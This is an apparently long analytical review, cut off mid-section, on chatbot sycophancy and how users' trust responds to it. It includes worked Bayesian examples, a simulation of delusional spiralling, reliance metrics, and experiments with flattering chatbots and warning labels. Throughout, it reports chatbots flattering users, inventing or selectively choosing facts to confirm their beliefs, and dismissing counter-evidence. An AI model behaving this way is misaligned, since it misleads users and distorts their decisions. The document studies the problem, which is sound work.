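People who have never seen a machine work commonly assume it is perfect, according to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*. Researchers call this the perfect automation schema. It would explain why trust in a machine can collapse after a single error that people would have forgiven in a colleague. A user who expects perfection might catch one empty compliment and stop using the chatbot.

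Newer evidence casts doubt on this. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022), Rieger, Roesler and Manzey had people assess loans, X-rays or chemical containers with advice from an AI, a conventional computer system or a human expert. Half the participants saw the adviser make an obvious error. Afterwards, participants reported more trust in the human than in the machines (in the X-ray task, the average ratings were 83 for the human and 66 for the AI), and an error reduced trust in the machines no more than it reduced trust in the human. Participants also underestimated how reliable all the advisers were, putting the advice in the X-ray task at 77% reliable when it was right at least 90% of the time.

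*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports a later X-ray experiment in which trust fell after errors and recovered once the advice was accurate again, to a similar extent for AI and human advisers. Participants trusted the AI less than a human expert but more than a human novice. Earlier studies may have found higher expectations of machines partly because they did not present the human adviser as an expert.

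How much trust people lose after noticing flattery may depend on whether they believe that automation works either perfectly or not at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates this all-or-none belief from high expectations of automation, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted a loss of trust after errors. The belief could therefore affect what people do once they notice flattery, even if it has no effect on whether they notice it. Nobody seems to have tested this with a flattering chatbot.

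Chatbot users' trust doesn't usually seem to collapse after errors. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of people said their experiences with invented facts had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease, and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had apparently first learned of such errors from an example in the survey.

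People also cope better with faults they can predict. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people continue to rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. Flattery is fairly predictable because it leans towards whatever the user already thinks, so it is possible to calculate a correction.

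### An assistant that agrees half the time

A hypothetical user answers yes/no questions, gets 60% of them right, and asks an assistant whether each answer is correct. Half the time, the assistant agrees regardless of whether the answer is right. The other half, it judges honestly and is right 80% of the time. The user can't tell which replies are honest.

The user gets 60 of 100 questions right. The assistant automatically agrees with 30 of those answers and honestly agrees with 24 of the other 30 (80%), so it agrees with 54 and disagrees with 6. Of the user's 40 wrong answers, it automatically agrees with 20 and mistakenly agrees with 4 more, so it agrees with 24 and disagrees with 16.

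| Reply | User was right | User was wrong | Chance that the user is right | The same if the assistant were always honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 54 | 24 | 69% | 86% |
| Disagrees | 6 | 16 | 27% | 27% |

When the assistant agrees, the user's confidence should therefore rise from 60% to only 69%, rather than the 86% that an honest assistant's agreement would justify. If it disagrees, the user's confidence should fall from 60% to 27%, the same as with an honest assistant.

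The reason for the asymmetry is easiest to see in odds. Before asking, the odds that the user is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Let s be the share of cases in which the assistant agrees automatically. Each reply multiplies the odds by the probability of getting that reply if the user is right, divided by the probability of getting it if the user is wrong:

agreement: [s + 0.8(1 − s)] / [s + 0.2(1 − s)]

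disagreement: 0.2(1 − s) / 0.8(1 − s) = 1/4

With s at 0.5, agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, compared with 4 for an honest assistant. Disagreement changes the odds by the same factor however often the assistant flatters, because the term (1 − s) cancels out. Flattery never produces an objection in this example, so every objection is honest. If the assistant agreed automatically 90% of the time, its agreement would raise the user's confidence to less than 62%. It would object to only about 4 answers in 100, but each objection would be just as strong evidence as before.

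The user should change their answer whenever the assistant disagrees. That gives 70 correct answers out of 100 (54 kept and 16 changed), compared with 60 for someone who ignores the assistant. Calibrated scepticism therefore means taking the assistant's disagreement more seriously than its agreement.

A user who reduced trust evenly would misjudge both agreement and disagreement. The assistant's replies are right on 70 of the 100 questions. A user who knew only that, and treated the assistant as an independent adviser with 70% accuracy, would be 78% confident in their own answer after agreement and 39% after disagreement. Both figures are too high, even though the user has the assistant's overall reliability exactly right. This is why Lee and See's specificity matters as well as calibration.

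In this example, someone who believed the assistant was completely honest would also get 70 answers right, since they too would switch after every objection. But they would misjudge when to get a second opinion. Suppose a wrong answer costs £1,000 and reliable advice costs £200. When the assistant agrees, the user's answer has a 31% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of £308, so the advice is worth buying. The trusting user thinks the chance is 14% and the expected loss £143, and doesn't buy it. After an objection, both users would switch, face a 27% chance of being wrong, and buy the advice. The trusting user therefore checks only when the assistant objects, although the final answer is slightly more likely to be wrong when the assistant agrees.

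Users may not realise that they have this problem, because flattery removes a common reason for abandoning a machine. Parasuraman and Riley write that disuse commonly results from false alarms. An honest assistant in the example would object to 80% of the user's wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The flattering assistant objects to 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It gives half as many false alarms, which makes it more agreeable to use, but it misses three times as many errors.

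*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is less than about 70–75% reliable. The assistant in the example is right 70% of the time, which is near that limit. It still adds ten correct answers because the user alone is right only 60% of the time, and because the arithmetic ignores the time and attention needed to consult the assistant.

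### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The advice to switch applies only to people who are less accurate than the assistant is when it judges honestly. A user who is right 90% of the time should be only 69% confident in her answer after an objection, which is a good reason to check it but not to switch. In real life, people also have to estimate their own accuracy, and flattery can distort the estimate. Lee and See report that operators rely less on a machine when their confidence in themselves is high and their trust in the machine is low. If months of praise have convinced Ruth that she has a talent for law, she may overrule objections she should heed.

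The example also assumes that the user and the assistant make their honest mistakes independently. If both have picked up the same popular myth, the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose its honest judgement is right 90% of the time when the user is right but only 65% of the time when the user is wrong, which is still 80% overall. Then even a completely honest assistant's agreement would justify only 79% confidence rather than 86%.

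Another assumption is that the assistant flatters equally often whether the user is right or wrong. If it flattered more often when the user was wrong, its agreement would be even weaker evidence that the user was right, and its objections would also be weaker evidence of a mistake.

A chatbot's objections aren't always honest either, because it can flatter people by disagreeing when they admit a fault. On emotional topics, a better rule is for people to give less weight to the answer they hoped for, whether or not it agrees with what they wrote.

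Finally, the user in the example knows how often the assistant flatters, but Ruth doesn't and can't look it up. This hardly matters for a single objection, because s cancels out. It matters a great deal in a long conversation on one subject, where she has to judge how often the chatbot flatters from the same replies she is using as evidence about the subject.

### When the user has to guess the flattery rate

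*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates that harder problem to explain delusional spiralling, in which people emerge from long chatbot conversations dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary reasoner who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

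In one of their illustrations, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. She states an opinion that reflects her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, like headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
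3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability π, it flatters her by making whichever claim best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief.

The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. For each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1, the team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which she ever became at least 99% sure. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), she did so in fewer than 1% of conversations, through bad luck with the headlines. The table shows the rates when the chatbot flattered.

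| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes the chatbot is impartial | Above the impartial rate from π = 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Lower, but still above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
| User knows it may flatter | Much lower; above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Above the impartial rate from π = 0.2, and rising with π |

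A chatbot can mislead even an ideal reasoner with only true facts by choosing which ones to show. A user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has two headlines to choose from. An impartial chatbot gives her an alarming headline 40% of the time. A flattering one gives her an alarming headline whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If vaccines really were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her an alarming headline 60% of the time. If she trusts the flattering chatbot to be impartial, she therefore sees slightly more support for her worry than she would expect if it were justified.

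Real people can be misled in the same way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and got another sequence from a chatbot. Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to choose sequences that fit their guess.

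Confidence moved in the opposite direction. It fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw random sequences, which was reasonable because most of their guesses were wrong. It rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and by almost 10 with the confirming one. The gap may be somewhat distorted because 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final rating. The task was a five-minute game with nothing at stake, and nobody told participants that the chatbot might be choosing its examples to suit them, so they were like Chandra and colleagues' trusting user.

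### Why knowing about flattery isn't enough

The user who knows about flattery starts out considering every value of π, the rate of flattery, equally likely. She knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies when it flatters and when it doesn't. She should be able to notice that it keeps agreeing with her, conclude that π is high, and discount its support, and on average she does. When π is high, she mostly learns that the chatbot is useless, and her belief stays near 50%.

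We can't assume that a user knows how often a chatbot flatters her, because different combinations of facts and flattery can produce the same mix of replies. Suppose the chatbot may invent facts and she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. If vaccines were dangerous and the chatbot were impartial, 60% of its replies would support her. If vaccines are safe and the chatbot flatters her a third of the time, the flattering third and 40% of the rest support her, which also comes to 60%. She can't tell these two situations apart, however many replies she collects.

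She could tell the two situations apart by saying that vaccines are safe, because the chatbot would then support her 40% of the time in the first and 73% in the second. But the surer she becomes that vaccines are dangerous, the less often she says they are safe. Ruth has the same problem if she only presents her own side of the quarrel.

One-sided support alone can't convince an ideal reasoner, though. Under the simulation's settings, if she only voiced her worry to a chatbot that may invent facts, its replies could make her at most 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, because flattery would explain the support nearly as well as real danger would. To reach 99%, she would also need some bad luck, such as saying several times that vaccines are safe and getting honest but alarming headlines in reply. She is right to heed those headlines, since they contradict her. But they also make the chatbot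 seem candid, so she gives its later support for her worry more weight than it deserves.

This may be why moderate flattery misleads her more than constant flattery when the chatbot can invent facts. She can easily recognise a chatbot that agrees with everything, but she comes to trust one that sometimes objects. If the chatbot reports only true facts, even constant flattery is hard to spot, because sometimes no fact supports her view and the chatbot has to give her one that doesn't. Chandra and colleagues found that a user who knew the chatbot might flatter her was more likely to be misled when it used only true facts than when it invented them. Preventing chatbots from inventing facts therefore helps trusting users but could make flattery harder for suspicious users to detect.

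### How much knowing helps

Knowing about flattery still helps a lot in this model. An ideal reasoner who is 99% sure of something is wrong at most 1% of the time, averaged over the situations she considered possible at the start. So, averaged over all values of π, she becomes 99% sure that safe vaccines are dangerous in at most one conversation in 99. If she knew π, like the user in the yes/no example, that limit would apply at every flattery rate. The trusting user has no such limit and is deluded half the time when every reply flatters her.

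The paper's title is therefore accurate, but readers could take it to mean that knowing about flattery is nearly useless. Chandra and colleagues describe this knowledge as valuable but not a complete cure. They compare the remaining risk to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. They also argue that small risks matter when so many people are exposed, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

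They regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a flattering chatbot. That is true only of people who, like the simulated user, get all their evidence from the chatbot. A real person can ask a doctor about vaccines, and Ruth can ask a tenants' association about her rent, and one reliable answer from such a source can settle a question that hundreds more chatbot replies could not.

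But outside evidence helps only if people accept it, and a chatbot can interfere with that too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations of this kind, found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when users brought it up. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots also ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas. Real users have to contend with praise and with the rewards of believing they are right, neither of which is in the simulation. Chandra and colleagues mention two users who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

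## What people do after they notice

Once Ruth decides that her chatbot flatters her, she has at least five options. She can discount only some of what it says, as calibrated scepticism requires. She can switch to another chatbot or stop using chatbots altogether. She can accept the flattery because she enjoys it or thinks it harmless. Or she can tell her friends that the chatbot flatters her and still follow its advice, much like the two users whose delusions continued to grow after they suspected flattery.

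A trust questionnaire can't separate these outcomes, because Ruth might give the chatbot the same low rating whether she discounted its agreement, stopped using it, or complained but still followed its advice.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Experiments on reliance often have people answer a question, see an AI's advice, and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for such data:

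- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both.

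Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. People who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, which means they switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They were reluctant to switch and barely distinguished good advice from bad, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. For people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, RAIR was higher (39%) and RSR was about the same (69%). Trust ratings were practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

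Both measures leave out all cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because when a person keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed, nobody can tell whether they are relying on the AI or on themselves. Excluding them is reasonable for most AI advice, but a sycophantic chatbot causes most of its harm by agreeing with people.

The assistant in the earlier example agrees automatically half the time. Of its user's 100 answers, it objects to 16 of the 40 wrong ones and 6 of the 60 right ones. RAIR therefore depends on 16 questions and RSR on 6, and neither measure covers the other 78. Suppose four people give the same first answers and then respond to the assistant differently.

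| Response | What the person does | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective discounting | Switches after every objection; looks up a third of the answers the assistant agreed with | 100% | 0% | 78 | Low for agreement, high for objections |
| Acceptance | Switches after every objection; looks up nothing | 100% | 0% | 70 | High |
| Distrust in words only | Switches after every objection; looks up nothing | 100% | 0% | 70 | Low |
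| Disuse | Keeps every first answer | 0% | 100% | 60 | Low |

The figure of 78 is based on the person picking answers to look up at random and always finding the truth, which corrects 8 of the 24 mistakes that the assistant endorsed. The person's RSR is 0% despite their calibrated scepticism, because they can't tell which of the assistant's objections are mistaken and their best available policy is to follow all of them.

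RAIR and RSR scores distinguish the person who ignores the assistant from the other three, whose scores are identical. To tell those three apart, a researcher has to record what people do after the assistant agrees with them, such as whether they look anything up, and how confident they become. A trust rating then separates the person who accepts the flattery from the one who complains about it. An experiment can identify people who switch to another chatbot only if it offers them one.

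Older measures include the cases of agreement but count them as reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI has over-relied on it. In the example, the assistant is wrong on 30 questions, and the person who ignores it would count as over-reliant on 24 of them because it had endorsed that person's own mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists another common measure, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. For the same person that share is 78%, which looks like heavy reliance.

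According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 13 studies measured over-reliance as a separate quantity, ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). These measures suit an adviser whose mistakes don't depend on what the user thinks. When the adviser flatters, researchers also need to record users' checking and confidence.

### A chatbot that never disagreed

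*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment on flattery and reliance. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the others used a version instructed to enthusiastically affirm everything the user said, whether or not it was true. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the other two. They were not allowed to search the web or use other outside help.

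Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version. The gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Average self-reported trust also fell among people who had used the sycophantic version and rose among the others.

Carro wanted to know whether people disliked the flattery itself or only the wrong answers it led to, so Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among those who used the sycophantic version without seeing the correct answers, 16 followed it throughout. Fifteen of them still said it was not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. One of the few positive comments was that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

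These 16 people expressed distrust of the chatbot and still followed it, but this doesn't show that they relied on it, because it always agreed with them and following it meant keeping their own answer. A participant who believed every word and one who thought the chatbot useless would both have submitted what they had first written. Schemmer and colleagues' RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for this chatbot, because it never disagreed with anyone. With standard ChatGPT, following the advice could mean giving up one's own answer, so the 94% and the 58% don't measure quite the same behaviour.

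It is also hard to say which participants behaved sensibly. A chatbot that agrees with everything provides no information, so participants lost nothing by skipping it. They also had no basis for trusting some answers and discounting others, because the chatbot never made a useful objection and they weren't allowed to check what it said.

The sample is another weakness. Carro excluded 70 of 170 participants (41%), either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. That malfunction could happen in only one of the two groups, so the exclusions may have made the groups differ. For example, if the chatbot tended to malfunction when someone's first answer was plainly wrong, the people left in the sycophantic group would have had better first answers than those excluded.

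The questionnaire results only partly support Carro's conclusion that trust fell whether or not people could check the answers. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, trust fell significantly for those who saw the correct answers (p = .0016) but did not change significantly for those who didn't (p = .26). If each subgroup had 25 people, the p-values imply changes of about 0.7 and 0.2 standard deviations. Learning that the chatbot had been wrong may well have caused most of the fall in trust.

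Still, a non-significant result in 25 people doesn't show that trust stayed the same, and the difference between the two changes is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Participants' behaviour fits Carro's conclusion rather better. About 16 in 25 of those who didn't see the answers followed the chatbot throughout, compared with about 13 in 25 of those who did, a difference small enough to be chance. Both rates are far below the 94% for standard ChatGPT. So people probably did rely less on an extremely flattering chatbot even without proof that it was wrong, but the experiment can't establish that their trust fell as much as it did among those with proof.

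Most participants who used the sycophantic version said they would use language models again. In that group, 38% said they would do so under other conditions, for example with standard ChatGPT or without a prompt that told the model what they believed. They blamed this version or the prompt and kept their trust in chatbots generally. But the ordinary version also flatters, only less conspicuously, so the problem isn't limited to this version or the prompt. People who have seen absurd flattery may conclude that flattery is always easy to spot.

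### What Reddit users report

People at home have more options than Carro's participants. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that some 54,000 users wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 keywords, read the results for recurring themes, and used word lists to estimate how common some themes were.

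Some users recognised flattery from stock phrases, such as an opening that called their question phenomenal. Others tested for it by submitting deliberately weak business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking the same thing in a different tone to see whether the answer changed. Many compared ChatGPT with another chatbot, an older version, a search engine or a book.

These tests vary in quality. Submitting a bad idea is a good test because the user knows what a candid reply would be. Comparing two chatbots is weaker because both may flatter, and when they disagree, either could be mistaken. Comparing a chatbot with one's memory of an older version is weaker still because the memory may be wrong. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that the trouble began after May. If the user meant April 2025, that was the month OpenAI withdrew an update for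 excessive flattery.

Many users who noticed flattery tried to change the chatbot's behaviour. Most commonly, they gave it a standing instruction to challenge bad reasoning or play a critical character. Some debated the wording in detail, and one reported that starting an instruction with "Be" worked better than starting it with "You are". Others changed their questions to avoid hinting at the answer they expected. For example, asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gives the chatbot less to agree with than asking whether bananas cause allergies and mentioning feeling ill after eating one.

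Some evidence suggests that instructions help. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the ordinary version of the model agreed with users' stated views on questions about language technology 72% of the time, compared with 55% when it was instructed to put accuracy first. A neutral rate would be 50%. But people who used the accuracy-first version liked it less, so some users who write such an instruction may later delete it.

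Asking an assistant to be critical can also make its objections less informative. In the earlier arithmetic, an objection was strong evidence of a mistake because flattery never led the assistant to object. Suppose the user tells the assistant to be critical, and it now objects automatically half the time and judges honestly the other half. It will object to 36 of the user's 60 right answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. After an objection, the user should be 50% confident that their answer is right, compared with 27% after an honest assistant's objection. The assistant's agreement, however, becomes as informative as an honest assistant's. A user who has asked for criticism should therefore give more weight to approval than to objections, the reverse of the usual rule, but few people are likely to do so. Neutral questions avoid the problem because they request neither criticism nor approval.

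Other users left the chatbot as it was and skimmed past the compliments to reach the content. This saves time, but it does nothing about unwarranted agreement.

Some people switched to another chatbot. One moved to Grok after it called an offensive joke rude, which that person found refreshingly honest. This was weak evidence that Grok flatters less, because a chatbot can object to a joke and still agree with a bad business plan. Others kept using ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it, which is sensible if flattery is worst on personal topics.

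One user's reaction falls outside the five outcomes and shows that noticing flattery can make people too doubtful of themselves as well as of the machine. This person believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then gave the project up after realising that the praise meant nothing. But empty praise is no evidence that a project is bad. The user should have gone back to their earlier opinion of it and asked someone else.

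Many users welcomed the flattery. Some who were dealing with trauma or isolation said that validation had helped them, and one compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. These users deliberately chose to accept the flattery. That may be reasonable for comfort, but they also get advice from the same chatbot, and enjoying its validation doesn't make its assessments of their plans more reliable.

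One person can respond in several ways. User 6606 tested ChatGPT with weak start-up ideas, configured it to push back, and was also the one who moved to Grok. A survey that asked each person to choose one response would miss this overlap.

### Who is missing from the forum

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, 10% expressed positive ones, 8% was about custom instructions, and only 1.3% was about lost trust. These figures are a poor measure of how common each response is. The search terms included "letter", "press" and "attitude", which bring in posts on other subjects, and counting emotional words is a crude way to tell whether someone likes being flattered. The researchers call the numbers approximate.

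A larger problem is that the people most likely to post are those who noticed the flattery, cared about it and kept using the system. People who noticed but didn't care have little reason to write about it, and those who gave up on chatbots have little reason to visit a forum about ChatGPT. Reddit users also tend to be younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public. The forum therefore probably makes elaborate instructions and tests look more common than they are.

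The posts may also describe people's behaviour inaccurately. Someone who says they ignore the compliments may still feel better about their work after reading them.

### Awareness and real decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recorded decisions as well as opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill, and asked which way they were leaning before any chat with the ordinary or the more sycophantic chatbot.

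In the average conversation, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's points supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Even so, people moved away from their first inclination, and the gap between those who leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that it would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of whose points were supportive, the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

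One explanation Conlon and Schwardmann suggest is that people decode flattery. A chatbot user could discount agreement just as an employer discounts a perfect transcript when every student gets top marks. Another is that the ordinary chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. The result for the more sycophantic chatbot fits either explanation, because it offered little besides agreement, and a user who discounts agreement would then have little reason to change their mind.

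The more sycophantic chatbot increased participants' certainty in their decisions by more than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less. The added certainty suggests that they did not fully discount its agreement, since fully discounted agreement should not have made them more certain. Like the trusting user in the earlier example, they may not have recognized when to get a second opinion.

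At the end of the study, participants named what they saw as the main downsides of AI. The ordinary chatbot affected the decisions of those who named sycophancy or flattery about as much as it affected everyone else's (p = .89 and .91). Knowing about the general problem is different from noticing flattery in a particular reply. But the result fits the experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, where labels changed how people saw the chatbot more than how it influenced them.

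### Staying or leaving

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose whether to keep the same chatbot, knowing that their choice might count. They wanted to keep it about 65% of the time. Whatever they noticed about the extra flattery, it reduced this figure by only 1.5 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Using a newer model rather than an older one raised it by 5 to 6 points.

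The ratings collected by Naveed and Fain, and by Cheng and colleagues, aren't evidence that flattery drives people away either. None of these studies identified which participants noticed the flattery, so the averages could hide a few who wanted to leave and others who wanted more.

People don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, then had them read advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. When participants chose which adviser they would ask, 40% of their choices went to one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Advisers that recommended the expected option each got about 30%, whether or not they gave reasons the person shared. A user who stops using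 a flattering chatbot might therefore stay with a candid one if it appeals to their values.

Reliance also depends on the task. When participants considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisers 12% of the time if they only wanted advice, but 38% if the adviser would act on their behalf. These advisers weren't flatterers, but the result suggests that people often stop using an adviser for some tasks and not others. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may refuse to let it send an email but still ask it what to write.

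Little is known about what happens over weeks or months. Du and colleagues expect that praise that seems mechanical or exaggerated will eventually tire people, who will then rely on the system less or abandon it. The three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* does not support this. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

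But these participants had agreed to talk to an assigned chatbot every other day, so they couldn't switch to another, and anyone who lost patience with it had to leave the study to stop using it. The researchers asked how validating the chatbot was only at the end, so nobody knows when each person noticed or whether their behaviour changed afterwards. No study seems to have followed people from the moment they noticed flattery. Such a study would be worth doing because in Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment, the effect of seeing through a flattering leaflet had largely worn off after three days.

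### Traits and the choice of response

No study seems to have tested whether a trait predicts which of the five responses people choose. The closest result is again from Conlon and Schwardmann. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination after talking to the ordinary chatbot than less frequent users did (p = .02). Practice may have taught the frequent users to discount the chatbot's agreement and look for the useful points. But these users also found the chats more useful and enjoyable, so they may just have paid more attention to everything the chatbot wrote.

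The Reddit posts suggest that how people respond to flattery depends on their circumstances. Users who welcomed it often described loneliness, low self-esteem or a crisis, while a person building a start-up wanted objections. The same person's needs could change within a week. Ruth might want sympathy on the evening she discovers the leak and a candid reading of her letter the next morning, though she would score the same on a personality questionnaire both days.

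People with a high need for cognition could be more likely to selectively discount the chatbot's answers, since checking answers takes effort and quitting doesn't. People who hold the all-or-none belief about automation might be more likely to quit. To test either idea, researchers would have to let people leave, switch or check as they pleased, and record what they did each time the chatbot agreed with them.

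## Whether warnings and training produce calibrated trust

Experiments with warnings and training give the clearest evidence on how awareness of flattery affects trust. Researchers can warn a randomly chosen half of a group that a chatbot flatters and tell the other half nothing. Any later difference in trust then comes from the warning, not from personality differences between people who tend to notice flattery and those who don't.

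A good warning would change trust selectively. If the user were warned about the earlier assistant, which agrees automatically half the time, she would gain less confidence from its agreement but respond to its objections as before.

### Four banners over a flattering chatbot

In the main experiment on flattery, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked with a chatbot about their own conflicts. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

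One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label, the kind recent US bills focus on, had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

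| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (is it honest and ethical?) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (is it competent?) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

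Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant, and even those are small. A drop of 0.18 means about 57% of people who saw the warning would trust the chatbot's morals less than the average person who saw no label.

The evidence that the warnings didn't reduce the chatbot's influence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the whole confidence interval for its effect fell short of 0.15, the smallest effect they thought would matter. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the longer warning's effect on repairing the conflict passes that test. The other three are inconclusive. The drop in people's belief that they were right (−0.09) counts as a failure, though it is barely smaller than the drop in perceived objectivity (−0.11), which counts as a success. Averaged over both warnings, the drop in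 people's belief that they were right is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of significance.

It's also unclear how much of the flattery's influence there was to remove, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot and participants rated how right they were only after the chat. In the study of 1,099 people described earlier, people blamed the other person no more after a single chat with a flattering chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Even people who completely discount the chatbot's approval probably still think they were right, based on their own view of the quarrel.

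The experiment had no candid chatbot for comparison either, which matters because participants in the study by Naveed and Fain already trusted the accuracy-first assistant less than the ordinary one. If a warning banner slightly lowers trust in any chatbot, users would trust the candid one even less. But the warning could also raise trust in a candid chatbot, because a user who reads it and is then contradicted might reasonably conclude that this chatbot is not simply agreeing with them.

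### Why flattery might survive a warning

The researchers offer three explanations for their result. One is that a label affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. Ratings of that feeling hardly changed (by 0.07 at most). This explanation also fits the department store leaflet, which people recognized as insincere but still responded to warmly. But the ratings can't show whether the explanation is right, because a warned user who has fully discounted the flattery could still truthfully report that the chatbot validated her.

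Another explanation is that a general warning doesn't feel personal. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Ruth might read the banner, think it applies to a vain colleague, and go back to her letter.

The researchers also suggest that a label could make people rely on the system more by giving them a false sense of understanding how it works. This seems the weakest of their three suggestions. They cite two works for it, and in one of them, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), students who read about how ChatGPT works felt better informed but followed its advice less.

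A duller possibility is that many participants never took the banner in. The paper reports no question about whether they remembered it.

### Warnings about persuasion

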